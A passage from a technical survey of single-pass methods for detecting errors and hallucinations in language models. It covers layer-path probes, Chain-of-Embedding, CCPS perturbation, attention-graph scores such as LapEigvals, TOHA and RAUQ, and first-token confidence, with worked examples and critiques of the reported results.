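| Local shape | Curvature | 1 − cos(m_(ℓ−1), m_ℓ) |
| Local shape | Update–state alignment | cos(m_ℓ, s_(ℓ−1)) |
| Endpoint | Direction to final | cos(s_ℓ, s_L) |
| Endpoint | Update to final | cos(m_ℓ, s_L) |
| Endpoint | Signed final support | Same number as update to final |
| Endpoint | Contradictory support | Size of update to final if negative, otherwise 0 |
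| Endpoint | Orthogonal mass fraction | √(1 − cos²(m_ℓ, s_L)) |
| Efficiency | Cumulative coherence | ‖s_ℓ‖ / (‖m_1‖ + … + ‖m_ℓ‖) |

Multiplying all the updates by ten would leave every feature unchanged, which helps when comparing models whose vectors differ in size. But the eleven features contain only seven separate measurements. Signed final support duplicates the update-to-final feature, contradictory support and orthogonal mass fraction can be computed from it, and curvature is one minus the consecutive cosine.

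Two small paths show how the features work. Each has three updates in two dimensions, and both end at (3, 0).

| | Straight path | Doubling-back path |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | (1, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) | (3, 4), (−3, 0), (3, −4) |
| Running totals | (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0) | (3, 4), (0, 4), (3, 0) |
| Lengths of updates | 1, 1, 1 | 5, 3, 5 |
| Curvature at layers 2 and 3 | 0, 0 | 1.6, 1.6 |
| Cumulative coherence | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0.5, 0.23 |
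| Direction to final | 1, 1, 1 | 0.6, 0, 1 |

For the first turn of the doubling-back path, the dot product of the two updates is 3 × (−3) + 4 × 0 = −9 and the product of their lengths is 15. The cosine is therefore −0.6 and the curvature 1.6. The whole path has a length of 13 but ends only 3 from its start, so its coherence is 3/13, or 0.23. If the initial vector and the attention updates also added up to the same total in both cases, the final hidden states would be identical, the model would give the same probabilities, and MSP could not distinguish the two paths.

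The scorer is a sparse logistic regression, which estimates the probability u that the answer is wrong:

u = σ(w · z + b), with z = [φ, p·φ]

Here φ lists the ten distinct features for every layer, p is the MSP, w holds the weights, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function. Each feature appears once on its own and once multiplied by MSP, so its effect can depend on how confident the model is. For example, if curvature at some layer had a weight of 0.2 on its own and 1 in the product, its combined weight would be 0.5 at an MSP of 0.3 and 1.17 at an MSP of 0.97. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, which makes 640 inputs. A penalty during training makes the weights "sparse" by pushing many of them to zero.

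Eusebi and colleagues fit a separate probe for each model and dataset. They train on 6,500 questions and use another 1,500 to choose among 64 penalty settings, then refit on all 8,000 and test on the remaining 2,000.

u is not a calibrated probability, despite the word "calibrated" in the title. Training gives the wrong answers the same total weight as the right answers. A probe with no useful features would therefore score every answer 0.5, even if the model were wrong on only 10% of the questions. The main results are AURC values, which don't measure calibration.

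### Results on 45 pairs of models and datasets

The experiments cover nine models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and five datasets of 10,000 four-option questions. The probe had a lower AURC than MSP on 41 of the 45 model-dataset pairs. The table shows the reduction across the nine models, with AURC multiplied by 100.

| Dataset | Task | Mean reduction | Smallest | Largest |
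|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 4.6 | −0.20 | 21.83 |
| CosmosQA | Reading comprehension | 0.3 | −0.18 | 0.83 |
| HellaSwag | Commonsense inference | 2.1 | 0.28 | 5.32 |
| HaluDial | Choosing a reply in a dialogue | 6.2 | 3.94 | 11.45 |
| HaluSum | Choosing a summary of a document | 16.8 | 9.65 | 21.06 |

The largest reduction was for the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, whose AURC on MMLU fell from 50.51 to 28.68. Averaged over all acceptance levels, the share of accepted answers that were wrong fell from about 51% to 29%. A random ordering has an AURC close to the model's overall error rate, so 50.51 could mean that MSP ranked the answers badly or that the model got about half of them wrong. Eusebi and colleagues do not report the model's accuracy, which is needed to tell which.

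Stronger models gained little on some tasks. On MMLU, AURC fell only from 11.09 to 10.86 for Qwen2.5-14B and rose from 11.63 to 11.83 for DeepSeek-67B. With 2,000 test questions and a single random split, changes this small could be due to chance. Model size matters less than these examples suggest, since the AURC for DeepSeek-67B dropped from 31.44 to 11.26 on HaluSum, while no model gained as much as one point on CosmosQA.

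The gains were largest where MSP was worst, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.78 between MSP's AURC and the reduction. Part of this correlation comes from the calculation itself, because the reduction is MSP's AURC minus the probe's. If the two AURCs were unrelated and equally variable, the correlation would still be about 0.7. An AURC of 1.5 also leaves little room for improvement.

A version of the probe that used only the path, without MSP, did better than MSP on 35 pairs, so the path contains information about errors. Eusebi and colleagues also trained a small neural network on the raw hidden states from all layers, and called its performance the "ceiling". Hidden states contain more information about errors than the path does. The probe equalled or beat the network on ten pairs, while their count of 24 includes pairs where the probe was up to one point worse. On HaluSum, the average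 AURC was 34.2 for MSP, 17.4 for the probe and 10.8 for the network.

The probe was trained on 8,000 labelled answers, while MSP used none. Training a scorer on MSP alone would not help much, because rescaling a score does not change how it ranks answers. But a logistic regression trained on all four option probabilities and the chosen letter could learn, for instance, that a model tends to pick A when it is uncertain. Comparing the probe with that regression would show how much of the gain depends on the path.

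### Two answers at the same confidence

Eusebi and colleagues show what MSP can miss by comparing two answers that Qwen2.5-14B gave on MMLU, one right and one wrong, both with an MSP near 0.97. In the first third of the network, the wrong answer's path already pointed towards its endpoint, with alignment about three standard deviations above the average for those layers. The right answer's path did not. It covered more of its length in the first half of the network, while the wrong answer's path covered more in the second half and was unusually straight there.

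The example shows that answers with equal confidence can take different paths, but not that wrong answers generally look like this one. Eleven features at 48 layers give 528 values per answer, so any two answers will differ somewhere. And the wrong answer's path here is straight, whereas Eusebi and colleagues describe the paths of wrong answers as generally curving, doubling back and drifting.

Their analysis of many answers is stronger evidence. They sorted answers into bins by MSP and computed AUROC within each bin. In every bin except the highest, MSP's AUROC was between 0.5 and 0.6, as expected when answers in the same bin have similar MSPs. The probe did better in nearly every bin, so its scores did not merely reproduce the model's confidence.

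They also examined which layers influence the score. From the 30% of answers in which Llama-3.2-3B was most confident, they paired wrong answers that the probe had flagged with right answers that it had cleared. The MSPs in each pair were within 0.02 of each other. In the 100 pairs with the largest difference in score, the influential features lay mostly in the second half of the network, and the size of the updates mattered most. The analysis helps explain the probe's successes, but it does not measure how often the probe succeeds, because it includes only pairs in which the probe was right about both answers.

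The pattern also depends on the task. For Qwen2.5-14B on HaluSum, large updates near the output predict errors, whereas on CosmosQA the probe's weights are smaller and spread over the whole network. Eusebi and colleagues interpret the HaluSum errors as premature commitment followed by late correction. But in the same probe, alignment with the endpoint about halfway through the network predicts a correct answer, which is hard to reconcile with that interpretation.

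### Chain-of-Embedding: a score without training

Labelled answers are expensive, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, propose a score that needs no training. Their method, Chain-of-Embedding, uses full hidden states instead of feed-forward updates. It handles answers of any length by averaging the hidden states of all the answer's tokens at each layer, so it follows the answer as a whole rather than one position. If h_ℓ is the average at layer ℓ, with h_0 the average before the first layer, each step between layers has a length and an angle:

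M_ℓ = ‖h_(ℓ+1) − h_ℓ‖

A_ℓ = the angle between h_ℓ and h_(ℓ+1)

The first version of the score, CoE-R, compares each step with the distance M_total and the angle A_total between h_0 and h_L:

CoE-R = (1/L) Σ (M_ℓ / M_total − A_ℓ / A_total)

A higher score means more confidence. The length term is the total path length divided by the distance between the two ends, and then by the number of layers. For the two small paths above, it is 3/(3 × 3) = 0.33 for the straight one and 13/(3 × 3) = 1.44 for the one that doubles back. Chain-of-Embedding therefore treats a detour as a sign of a correct answer. Wang and colleagues found that correct answers did take "more convoluted" paths, whereas the HaluSum probe associates efficient paths near the output with correct answers. These findings are compatible because the first concerns averaged hidden states over whole solutions and the second concerns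 feed-forward updates behind a single letter, but they rule out a general rule that a straight path means a reliable answer.

The second version, CoE-C, treats each step as an arrow of length M_ℓ at angle A_ℓ, averages the arrows and measures the length of the result:

CoE-C = (1/L) √((Σ M_ℓ cos A_ℓ)² + (Σ M_ℓ sin A_ℓ)²)

Arrows at different angles partly cancel when averaged. The average of two arrows of length 1 at 0° and 60° has a length of 0.87. If both arrows point at 60°, the average has a length of 1, the same as if both point at 10°. If the step lengths are fixed, CoE-C therefore depends on how much the angles differ from one another, not on how large they are. Wang and colleagues argue that larger angles still tend to lower the score in practice.

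They tested both versions on seven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote out its reasoning before answering. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Domain | MSP | CoE-R | CoE-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.650 | 0.694 | 0.752 |
| Reasoning | 0.546 | 0.632 | 0.635 |
| Knowledge | 0.545 | 0.637 | 0.639 |
| Understanding | 0.583 | 0.665 | 0.650 |

These are clear improvements over MSP, though the results remain modest outside mathematics. Wang and colleagues also used labels to design the score. After comparing right and wrong answers from Qwen2-7B, on datasets they also used in the main test, they decided that long steps should raise the score and large angles lower it. That choice doesn't suit every model. For Qwen1.5-7B on mathematics, CoE-R had an AUROC of 0.384, so reversing its ranking would have worked better. CoE-C's was 0.772 on the same answers.

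Answer length could also affect these results. Averaging over more tokens cancels more of the variation between them, which changes the distances between layers, and longer solutions may be wrong more often. As with Structural Confidence, token count alone would be a useful baseline.

Training can improve accuracy on familiar questions. Wang and colleagues compared CoE-C with ITI, a probe trained on TruthfulQA. ITI scored higher on that dataset (0.835 against 0.747), but it fell below 0.5 on three datasets of mathematics and theorem questions that were not in its training data. CoE-C scored between 0.605 and 0.750 on those three.

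Chain-of-Embedding did less well in an independent test by Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, which applied it to single reasoning steps written by Llama 3.1 8B. On steps from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, CoE-R scored 0.524 and CoE-C 0.536, both slightly below MSP's 0.549. CoE-C beat MSP only on synthetic arithmetic (0.694 against 0.619), and neither version beat it on Boolean logic. The method was built for whole answers, for which Wang and colleagues report about 0.71 on GSM8K with the earlier Llama3-8B. It may be able to flag a doubtful solution but not locate the faulty step.

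Two later methods also work from layer to layer. *ICR Probe* (2025) scores each layer's update to the residual stream, averages each layer's scores over the answer's tokens, and feeds these averages into a small trained network. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) averages hidden states over each reasoning step to find factual errors. It attributes the difference between sound and faulty steps to the sequence of layers rather than to any single layer.

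### CCPS: how far to push before the answer changes

*Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2025) uses only the final hidden state, not the layers before it. Its method, CCPS, pushes that state in the direction that most quickly makes the chosen token less likely, then records how the model's output changes. If the token is still the model's choice after a strong push, the method treats that as a sign of confidence.

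For a token t with final hidden state H, the direction is the gradient of the negative log-probability, scaled to length 1:

J = ∇_H (−log P(t | H)), d = J / ‖J‖

The program moves the state five times, by distances ε of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20:

H_ε = H + ε·d

The model's output layer converts each new state into logits. The program uses the original and changed outputs to compute 75 features per token, including the original probability and entropy, the smallest push that changes the top token, and how much the probability distribution changes. A small neural network trained on labelled answers turns these features into a confidence score.

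Suppose there are only two tokens, the chosen one leads by 6 logits, and each unit of push reduces the lead by 0.5. As the push increases from 0 to 20 in steps of 4, the chosen token's probability falls from 0.998 to 0.982, 0.881, 0.5, 0.119 and 0.018, so the choice changes just after a push of 12. With a starting lead of 2, it would change just after a push of 4. Here the distance to the change is the original lead divided by the rate at which it shrinks, so it largely repeats the information in the probability. A real vocabulary has over 100,000 tokens, the rate varies, and the push can favour a token other than the original runner-up. The perturbation can then add information, but all of it comes from the final hidden state and the output layer.

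Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained the scorer on other question collections and tested it on MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro, using four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

| Test | AUROC across the four models | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 0.771–0.833 | 5.8–6.5 |
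| MMLU-Pro, multiple choice | 0.679–0.778 | 4.2–4.6 |
| MMLU, open-ended | 0.664–0.714 | 6.7–8.7 |

On average, CCPS reduced the calibration error by about 55% compared with the strongest earlier method. Its advantage was less consistent on open-ended answers, which the experiment limited to 30 tokens. Calibration-Tuning, which fine-tunes the language model to judge its own answers, had a higher AUROC than CCPS on these answers for the two smaller models (0.709 against 0.693, and 0.693 against 0.666).

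The baselines do not include plain MSP. The original probability and entropy are among the 75 features, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that entropy was consistently important. The gap between the top two tokens after a push and the size of the push needed to change the answer also mattered. Comparing the method with a scorer trained on only the original probabilities would show how much the pushes contribute.

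### Does the extra computation still count as single-pass?

The eleven-feature probe and Chain-of-Embedding are clearly single-pass methods. The probe needs one vector per layer, which the model computes anyway, and a few hundred multiplications and additions to produce the final score. Wang and colleagues found that Chain-of-Embedding took about 1.1 milliseconds on a GSM8K answer that Llama3-8B took 12.6 seconds to generate.

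CCPS also generates no further answers, so it fits the definition, but it takes noticeably more computation. For every answer token, it computes a gradient and runs the output layer five more times. In Llama-3.1-8B, the output layer is a 4,096 by 128,256 matrix, which has about 525 million entries. Five runs and a gradient through it take roughly 3.2 billion multiplications, about two-fifths of a full pass through the model for one token. For Qwen2.5-32B, the share is closer to a seventh. Generating ten further answers of the same length would take about ten full passes per token.

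By contrast, *Beyond Confidence* (2026) describes a stability test that belongs with the sampling-based methods because it requires generating additional text. The test perturbs the start of the model's reasoning, generates a continuation from each perturbed version and measures how much the confidence varies. Across five models, stability predicted whether the unperturbed answer was right with an AUROC of 0.668 to 0.745.

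### Path shape and the cause of an error

Suppose wrong answers tend to have paths that bend sharply in the late layers. The bend could cause the error, for instance if a late update overwrites a correct choice. But an unfamiliar topic could produce both the bend and the error, if the model lacks the necessary fact and its updates point in different directions. Straightening the path would not supply the missing fact. The bend could also be a side effect of a subject or an answer letter on which the model happens to do badly.

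We cannot distinguish between these explanations from the probe's weights. The weights show which features help to predict errors when combined with all the others, and some features carry the same information. Curvature, for example, is one minus the consecutive cosine, so weight can move from one to the other without changing any score, as long as the terms that do not depend on the path are adjusted to compensate.

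A correlation is enough for deciding which answers to review, as long as it holds for new questions. Knowing the cause matters more when the questions change. The probe's gains over MSP carried over to unseen datasets in only some of the preliminary tests by Eusebi and colleagues.

Testing for a cause requires changing the computation. Zhao and colleagues did this in a case study with Llama 3.1 8B. They first replaced its feed-forward networks with substitutes whose internal features are easier to interpret. When asked to evaluate (7*((5+9)+7)), the model correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the remaining 7. A classifier trained on graphs of the model's computation flagged the step, and the researchers traced the error to an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero and ran the step again, the model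 added 14 and 7 and reached the correct answer, 147. In another case, they corrected an error by strengthening a feature that was too weak.

These interventions are good evidence that particular features contributed to particular errors, but weaker evidence about the overall shape of the computation. Removing the features that described the shape of the graph lowered the classifier's AUROC on arithmetic only from 0.925 to 0.909. A comparable experiment on the layer path would shrink the large late updates on HaluSum questions and count how many answers change from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

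## Attention patterns read as graphs

Eusebi and colleagues' probe uses only feed-forward updates, so it has no direct record of which earlier words the model drew on. Attention weights provide such a record. The weights that an attention head computes at each token, stacked in order, form a square table called an attention map, in which a_ij is the weight that token i gives to token j. All entries above the diagonal are zero because a token cannot attend to later tokens.

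The same table describes a graph. Each token in the prompt and the answer is a node, and an edge of weight a_ij runs from token i to each token j that it attends to. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so a single answer produces 1,024 graphs on the same set of nodes.

### LapEigvals: one number per token

Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, suspected that a model makes errors when something obstructs the flow of information between tokens. Researchers often look for bottlenecks in a graph through the eigenvalues of its Laplacian, a matrix built from the edge weights. Their method, LapEigvals, defines the Laplacian of each head's map as

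L = D − A

where A is the attention map and D is a diagonal matrix. The entry D_ii is the average weight that token i receives, taken over all tokens that can attend to it, including itself.

Suppose three tokens have the following attention map.

| | To token 1 | To token 2 | To token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| From token 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| From token 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
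| Average received (D) | 2.1/3 = 0.7 | 0.8/2 = 0.4 | 0.1/1 = 0.1 |
| Average received minus self-attention | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |

The rows of L are (−0.3, 0, 0), (−0.8, 0.2, 0) and (−0.3, −0.6, 0). Its eigenvalues are the values of λ that make the determinant of L − λI zero. The determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries, so the equation is

(−0.3 − λ)(0.2 − λ)(0 − λ) = 0

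and the eigenvalues are −0.3, 0.2 and 0, the numbers on the diagonal. LapEigvals therefore needs only averages and subtractions. The symmetric Laplacian that Structural Confidence builds from BERT's hidden states has no such shortcut.

For each head, the program sorts the eigenvalues and keeps the k largest. With k = 100, Llama-3.1-8B yields 102,400 numbers per answer. Principal component analysis reduces them to 512, and a logistic regression turns those into a score. Training the regression requires labelled answers, so Binkowski and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini mark each answer as right or wrong and discarded those it could not judge. They used 80% of the rest for training and 20% for testing.

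They tested three models on six question-answering datasets. The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B, with answers sampled at temperature 1.

| Dataset | LapEigvals | AttnEigvals | AttnLogDet | AttentionScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.830 | 0.782 | 0.769 | 0.493 |
| HaluEvalQA | 0.874 | 0.819 | 0.827 | 0.589 |
| NQ-Open | 0.827 | 0.790 | 0.793 | 0.556 |
| SQuADv2 | 0.791 | 0.768 | 0.748 | 0.538 |
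| TriviaQA | 0.889 | 0.843 | 0.842 | 0.532 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.829 | 0.833 | 0.814 | 0.541 |

All the baselines use the diagonal of the attention map, which holds each token's attention to itself. AttnEigvals keeps the largest of these weights, and AttnLogDet adds up their logarithms to give one number per head. Both methods train the same kind of probe as LapEigvals. AttentionScore combines the logarithms into a single score without training.

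LapEigvals had an AUROC between 0.693 and 0.832 on Llama-3.2-3B and between 0.777 and 0.872 on Phi-3.5. Across the three models, it had the highest AUROC in 14 of 18 comparisons. Three of the four exceptions were on TruthfulQA, which has only 817 questions. At most 654 answers were therefore available to train a regression with 512 inputs, and the test answers were too few to distinguish a difference of 0.004 from chance.

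These are strong results for a scorer that uses no token probabilities, but the baselines leave out MSP and probes trained on hidden states. The experiment supports LapEigvals as a way to summarise attention maps, but it does not show that attention is the best signal for detecting errors. Binkowski and colleagues tried five values of k and reported the best, apparently without using separate questions to choose it, which may have raised the scores slightly.

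### What the eigenvalues leave out

*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that each eigenvalue is a token's "sink score" minus its self-attention. An attention sink is a token, often the first in the text, that receives a large share of later tokens' attention even if it carries little content. LapEigvals thus measures how much attention individual tokens receive, which differs from the original idea of a bottleneck.

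A token's average also doesn't show which tokens its attention came from. Suppose token 3 gives weights of 0.5 and 0.1 to tokens 1 and 2, while token 4 gives them 0.1 and 0.5. If tokens 3 and 4 swap those weights, information flows differently but the eigenvalues stay the same. *Spectral Geometry of Attention* (2026) tried a denser matrix whose eigenvalues take more computation to find. With few eigenvalues per head, features from this matrix often performed as well as or better than the Laplacian features, though richer Laplacian features could match them.

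*Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (2026) objects that Binkowski and colleagues never showed how the eigenvalues change when an answer is wrong. They did find that on TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, Laplacian eigenvalues differed significantly between right and wrong answers in 91% of heads, compared with 80% for AttentionScore. But they treated each of a head's ten largest eigenvalues as a separate example, which gave the Laplacian test ten times as many data points and made small differences easier to detect. The two percentages are therefore not comparable, and neither shows whether the eigenvalues tend to rise or fall in wrong answers.

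Text length is another possible influence. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) argues that Laplacian features depend on length because the total attention a token receives grows as more tokens follow it. Binkowski and colleagues divide this total by the number of those tokens, which removes that effect, but the features still depend on length. If every token spreads its attention evenly, the tenth-largest eigenvalue is about −0.71 for a text of 10 tokens and −0.0005 for a text of 100.

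Much of the signal may also come from the question. The attention rows of the prompt are fixed before the model writes its first answer token. With a prompt of 200 tokens and an answer of 10, only 10 of the 210 weights in the average attention received by the first token come from the answer. The probe could learn which questions are hard. That would help predict errors, but it could not separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Running the same probe on the prompt alone would measure how much of the signal comes from the question.

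### The lookback ratio and grounding

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system retrieves documents and places them in the prompt, and attention indicates how much the model draws on them as it writes. Attention gives less direct evidence about facts stored in the model's parameters, because the prompt has no tokens for those facts that the model could attend to. Attention methods therefore often target grounding, although LapEigvals was trained to predict correctness.

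*Lookback Lens* (2024) introduced a simple measurement for this purpose, the lookback ratio. For each answer token and each head, it compares the average weight on the prompt, Ā_p, with the average weight on the answer so far, Ā_r:

lookback ratio = Ā_p / (Ā_p + Ā_r)

Suppose a head puts a total weight of 0.6 on 100 prompt tokens and 0.4 on 20 earlier answer tokens. The average weights per token are 0.006 and 0.02, so the ratio is 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.02) = 0.23, even though most of the weight went to the prompt. Because the formula uses averages, even attention across all tokens gives a ratio of 0.5, however long the prompt and answer are. In the formula given in *LEMON* (2026), Ā_r, the average weight on earlier answer tokens, is zero for the first answer token. That token's ratio is therefore always 1, and a one-token answer would get the same value from every head.

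A linear classifier then learns from labelled examples which heads' ratios indicate unsupported text. In the original experiments on question answering and summarisation, it did slightly better than a classifier trained on hidden states.

A high ratio does not guarantee that the answer follows from the document. If a passage discusses drugs for both KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D, a model can attend closely to it and still copy the wrong drug. Even a perfect grounding detector can pass false answers and flag true ones. Suppose the prompt contains an encyclopedia article from 2005, which counts Pluto as a planet, and the user asks how many planets the solar system has. The detector should pass "nine", which the article supports, and flag "eight", which has been the correct answer since astronomers reclassified Pluto in 2006.

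### TOHA: how far the answer lies from the prompt

The lookback ratio treats attention to earlier answer tokens as a sign of poor grounding, even though those tokens may be based on the document. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Yugay and colleagues, 2025) presents TOHA, a method for RAG that takes these indirect links to the document into account.

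The program takes the attention maps for the prompt and the answer as input. For each head, it sets the distance between two tokens to 1 − a, where a is the attention weight between them, so strong attention makes them close. It treats the prompt as already connected, then links every answer token to the prompt, directly or through other answer tokens, using the set of edges with the smallest total length. This set is called a minimum spanning forest, and its total length is the head's topological divergence.

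In a two-token answer, the first token might give its largest prompt attention weight, 0.7, to a word in the document. The second might give 0.8 to the first answer token and at most 0.1 to any word in the prompt.

| Link | Attention | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| First answer token to prompt | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Second answer token to first | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Second answer token to prompt | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The shortest set of links uses the first two rows, giving a divergence of 0.5. If the first token's largest prompt weight were only 0.2, its distance would rise to 0.8 and the divergence to 1.0. In both cases, the second token has a low lookback ratio because it attends mostly to the first. TOHA accounts for whether the first token is strongly linked to the prompt.

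The divergence adds up one link per answer token, so scores for answers of different lengths are comparable only after dividing by the token count. For a one-token answer, the divergence is 1 minus the largest attention weight on any prompt token. An attention sink can make an answer look well grounded. If an answer token places 0.9 of its attention weight on the prompt's first token, the distance between them is only 0.1, even though the first token may contain nothing relevant.

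Bazarova and colleagues use a small set of labelled examples to find the heads whose divergence differs most between hallucinated and grounded answers. They then score new answers using those heads, without training a classifier. Another variant needs no labels. Their main finding is that higher divergence in certain heads goes with hallucinated answers across datasets, so a few labels may be enough to find heads that are also useful on other datasets.

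TOHA treats each head's attention map separately. *HalluZig* (Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey, 2026) instead tracks how the graph's connections appear and disappear across the sequence of attention maps.

### RAUQ: attention as a weight on token probabilities

*Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) uses a much smaller part of the graph, the edge from each answer token to the one just before it. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues asked Llama-3.1 8B what King Henry is holding in a portrait of Henry VIII. The correct answer is gloves and a dagger, but the model wrote "falcon". One head in layer 29 gave high weight to the preceding token throughout the answer, except at "falcon", where the weight dropped sharply. Most other heads gave that token little weight throughout.

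Their method, RAUQ, combines this signal with token probabilities. In each layer, the program selects the head that gives the most attention to the preceding token, averaged over the answer. It then computes a confidence c_i for each answer token:

c_1 = p_1

c_i = α·p_i + (1 − α)·a_i·c_(i−1)

Here p_i is the probability of token i, a_i is the selected head's weight on the preceding token, and α sets the balance between them. Because c_i depends on c_(i−1), low confidence in one token lowers confidence in the next. This matters when a model makes an uncertain guess and then continues confidently from it. Each layer's uncertainty is the average of −log c_i, and the final score is the highest uncertainty among the middle third of the layers.

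Suppose an answer has three tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, and α is 0.2.

| | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ | Layer's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention stays at 0.6 | 0.900 | 0.612 | 0.474 | 0.45 |
| Attention drops to 0.1 at token 3 | 0.900 | 0.612 | 0.229 | 0.69 |

The average of −log p is 0.105 in both cases, so only the attention weight separates them.

The example also shows that short answers can look safer simply because they are short, and averaging does not remove this effect. Even when attention stays at 0.6, confidence falls from 0.9 towards a limit of 0.346. With the same probability and attention at every token, uncertainty is 0.11 for a one-token answer, 0.45 for three tokens and close to 1.06 for a very long answer.

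RAUQ needs no labels to score an answer, though Vazhentsev and colleagues used a small dataset to choose α. They set α to 0.2 for base models. For instruction-tuned models, which most people use, they replaced p_i with an entropy-based measure and set α to 0.9, so attention has much less influence.

They tested nine models on twelve datasets for question answering, summarisation and translation. Their main measure is the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which is based on how much the quality of the remaining answers improves as a system discards the most uncertain ones, up to half of all answers. Discarding at random scores 0, and a perfect ordering scores 1. The table shows the average PRR for Llama-3.1 8B as they added parts of RAUQ to AttentionScore.

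| Method | Mean PRR |
|---|---|
| Original AttentionScore | 0.069 |
| Answer tokens only | 0.101 |
| Answer tokens and selected heads | 0.144 |
| Full RAUQ | 0.413 |

The last step, which adds token probabilities and carries confidence forward, accounts for most of the increase. Attention also contributes. Setting α to 1 removes attention and makes RAUQ equivalent to perplexity, a standard score based on average log-probability, but the best results on every task except MMLU came with α between 0.2 and 0.5. The advantage over perplexity can be small. For summarisation, it was 0.017 on Gemma-2 9B, and perplexity did better than RAUQ on Qwen-2.5 7B.

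Most of the wrong answers that RAUQ scored as safe on TruthfulQA repeated common misconceptions. Sampling has the same weakness and takes far longer. Semantic entropy, a sampling method, added 450% to the running time of Llama-3.1 8B, while RAUQ added 0.3%.

### The cost of reading attention

All these methods, including RAUQ, need white-box access to the model. A LapEigvals probe also depends on the number of layers and heads, so a model with a different layout needs its own probe.

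Memory is the next obstacle, because an attention map for T tokens has T² entries. At two bytes per attention weight, the 1,024 maps of Llama-3.1-8B take up about 2 gigabytes for 1,000 tokens and 205 gigabytes for 10,000. The hidden states from all 32 layers take up only 2.6 gigabytes for 10,000 tokens. Document-based systems can easily reach 10,000 tokens, and grounding checks are most useful for these systems.

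A careful implementation can avoid storing the full maps. LapEigvals needs only each token's average received weight and its self-attention, RAUQ needs one weight per head for each answer token, and TOHA can ignore the attention between prompt tokens. But much of the fast software for running transformers computes attention in small blocks and never stores the weights, so obtaining them means changing that software or switching to a slower version. RAUQ's 0.3% overhead covers the scoring in one experimental set-up, and the overhead could be considerably higher for a service that had to make this switch.

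Newer forms of attention can also make graph methods harder to apply. Liang and colleagues list several, including grouped-query, multi-head latent and sliding-window attention. In grouped-query attention, several heads share key vectors but keep separate attention maps, so the methods still apply. Multi-head latent attention compresses the key vectors, and a program may have to reconstruct the attention weights from them.

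Sliding-window attention changes the graph because each token can attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. A document outside the window gets no direct weight, although its content may still reach the answer through intermediate tokens and layers. A lookback ratio would then make the document look ignored. *Geometry of Reason*, which uses attention graphs to judge mathematical reasoning, found that sliding-window attention changed which graph measurement best separated valid from invalid reasoning. A measurement that works on one model may therefore need replacing on another, even if both expose their weights.

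Some models have no attention maps. Vazhentsev and colleagues tried replacing RAUQ's attention weights with Layer Integrated Gradients, which uses gradients to estimate how much each part of a layer contributes to the output. PRR fell by only 0.4% on average. This substitution might let RAUQ work on other architectures, but computing gradients would reduce some of its speed advantage.

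## Signals in the text and its token probabilities

Token probabilities are available whatever form of attention a model uses, as long as the provider returns them. A program can track how they rise and fall over an answer. It can also measure features of the text, such as its length and how often the model switches from one line of reasoning to another. None of these measurements requires hidden states or attention maps.

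### First-token confidence

A short factual answer often gives away most of its content in its first word. Gabriel and Wang, in *The First Token Knows*, a workshop paper from August 2026, estimate confidence from that position alone. The model answers once, with greedy decoding. A program skips spaces, punctuation and openings such as "Answer:", takes the 100 most probable tokens at the next position, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 and computes

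φ = 1 − H / log 100, with H = −Σ p log p

The score φ is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. For the capital-of-France example, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, H is 0.80 and φ is 0.83. Two tokens at 0.5 each give a φ of 0.85. First-token confidence therefore ranks an even split between two candidates above a clear preference among three, while MSP would reverse that order. Gabriel and Wang did not test the top token's probability on its own, so their results do not show whether entropy improves on it.

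Three open models (7 to 8 billion parameters) each answered 1,000 questions from PopQA and 1,000 from TriviaQA, without any documents to consult. For comparison, Gabriel and Wang sampled ten more answers to each question and measured how many agreed with the first. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Score | Answers generated | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 1 | 0.875 | 0.764 |
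| Agreement in meaning | 11 | 0.839 | 0.748 |
| Agreement in exact wording | 11 | 0.834 | 0.748 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.705 | 0.695 |

The first token's probabilities had a statistically significant advantage over agreement in meaning among ten extra answers in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset, so Gabriel and Wang describe the two methods as matched. Combining them raised AUROC by an average of 0.021, so for questions like these, the extra answers add little information beyond the first token's probabilities.

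Gabriel and Wang tested only short English answers from fairly small models, and they warn that the score will miss errors the model makes with high confidence. It can also miss errors that come later in the answer. For example, the correct target for Sotorasib is KRAS G12C, but the wrong answer KRAS G12D begins with the same letters, so a model can assign a high probability to the first token even when its probability for the last token is low.

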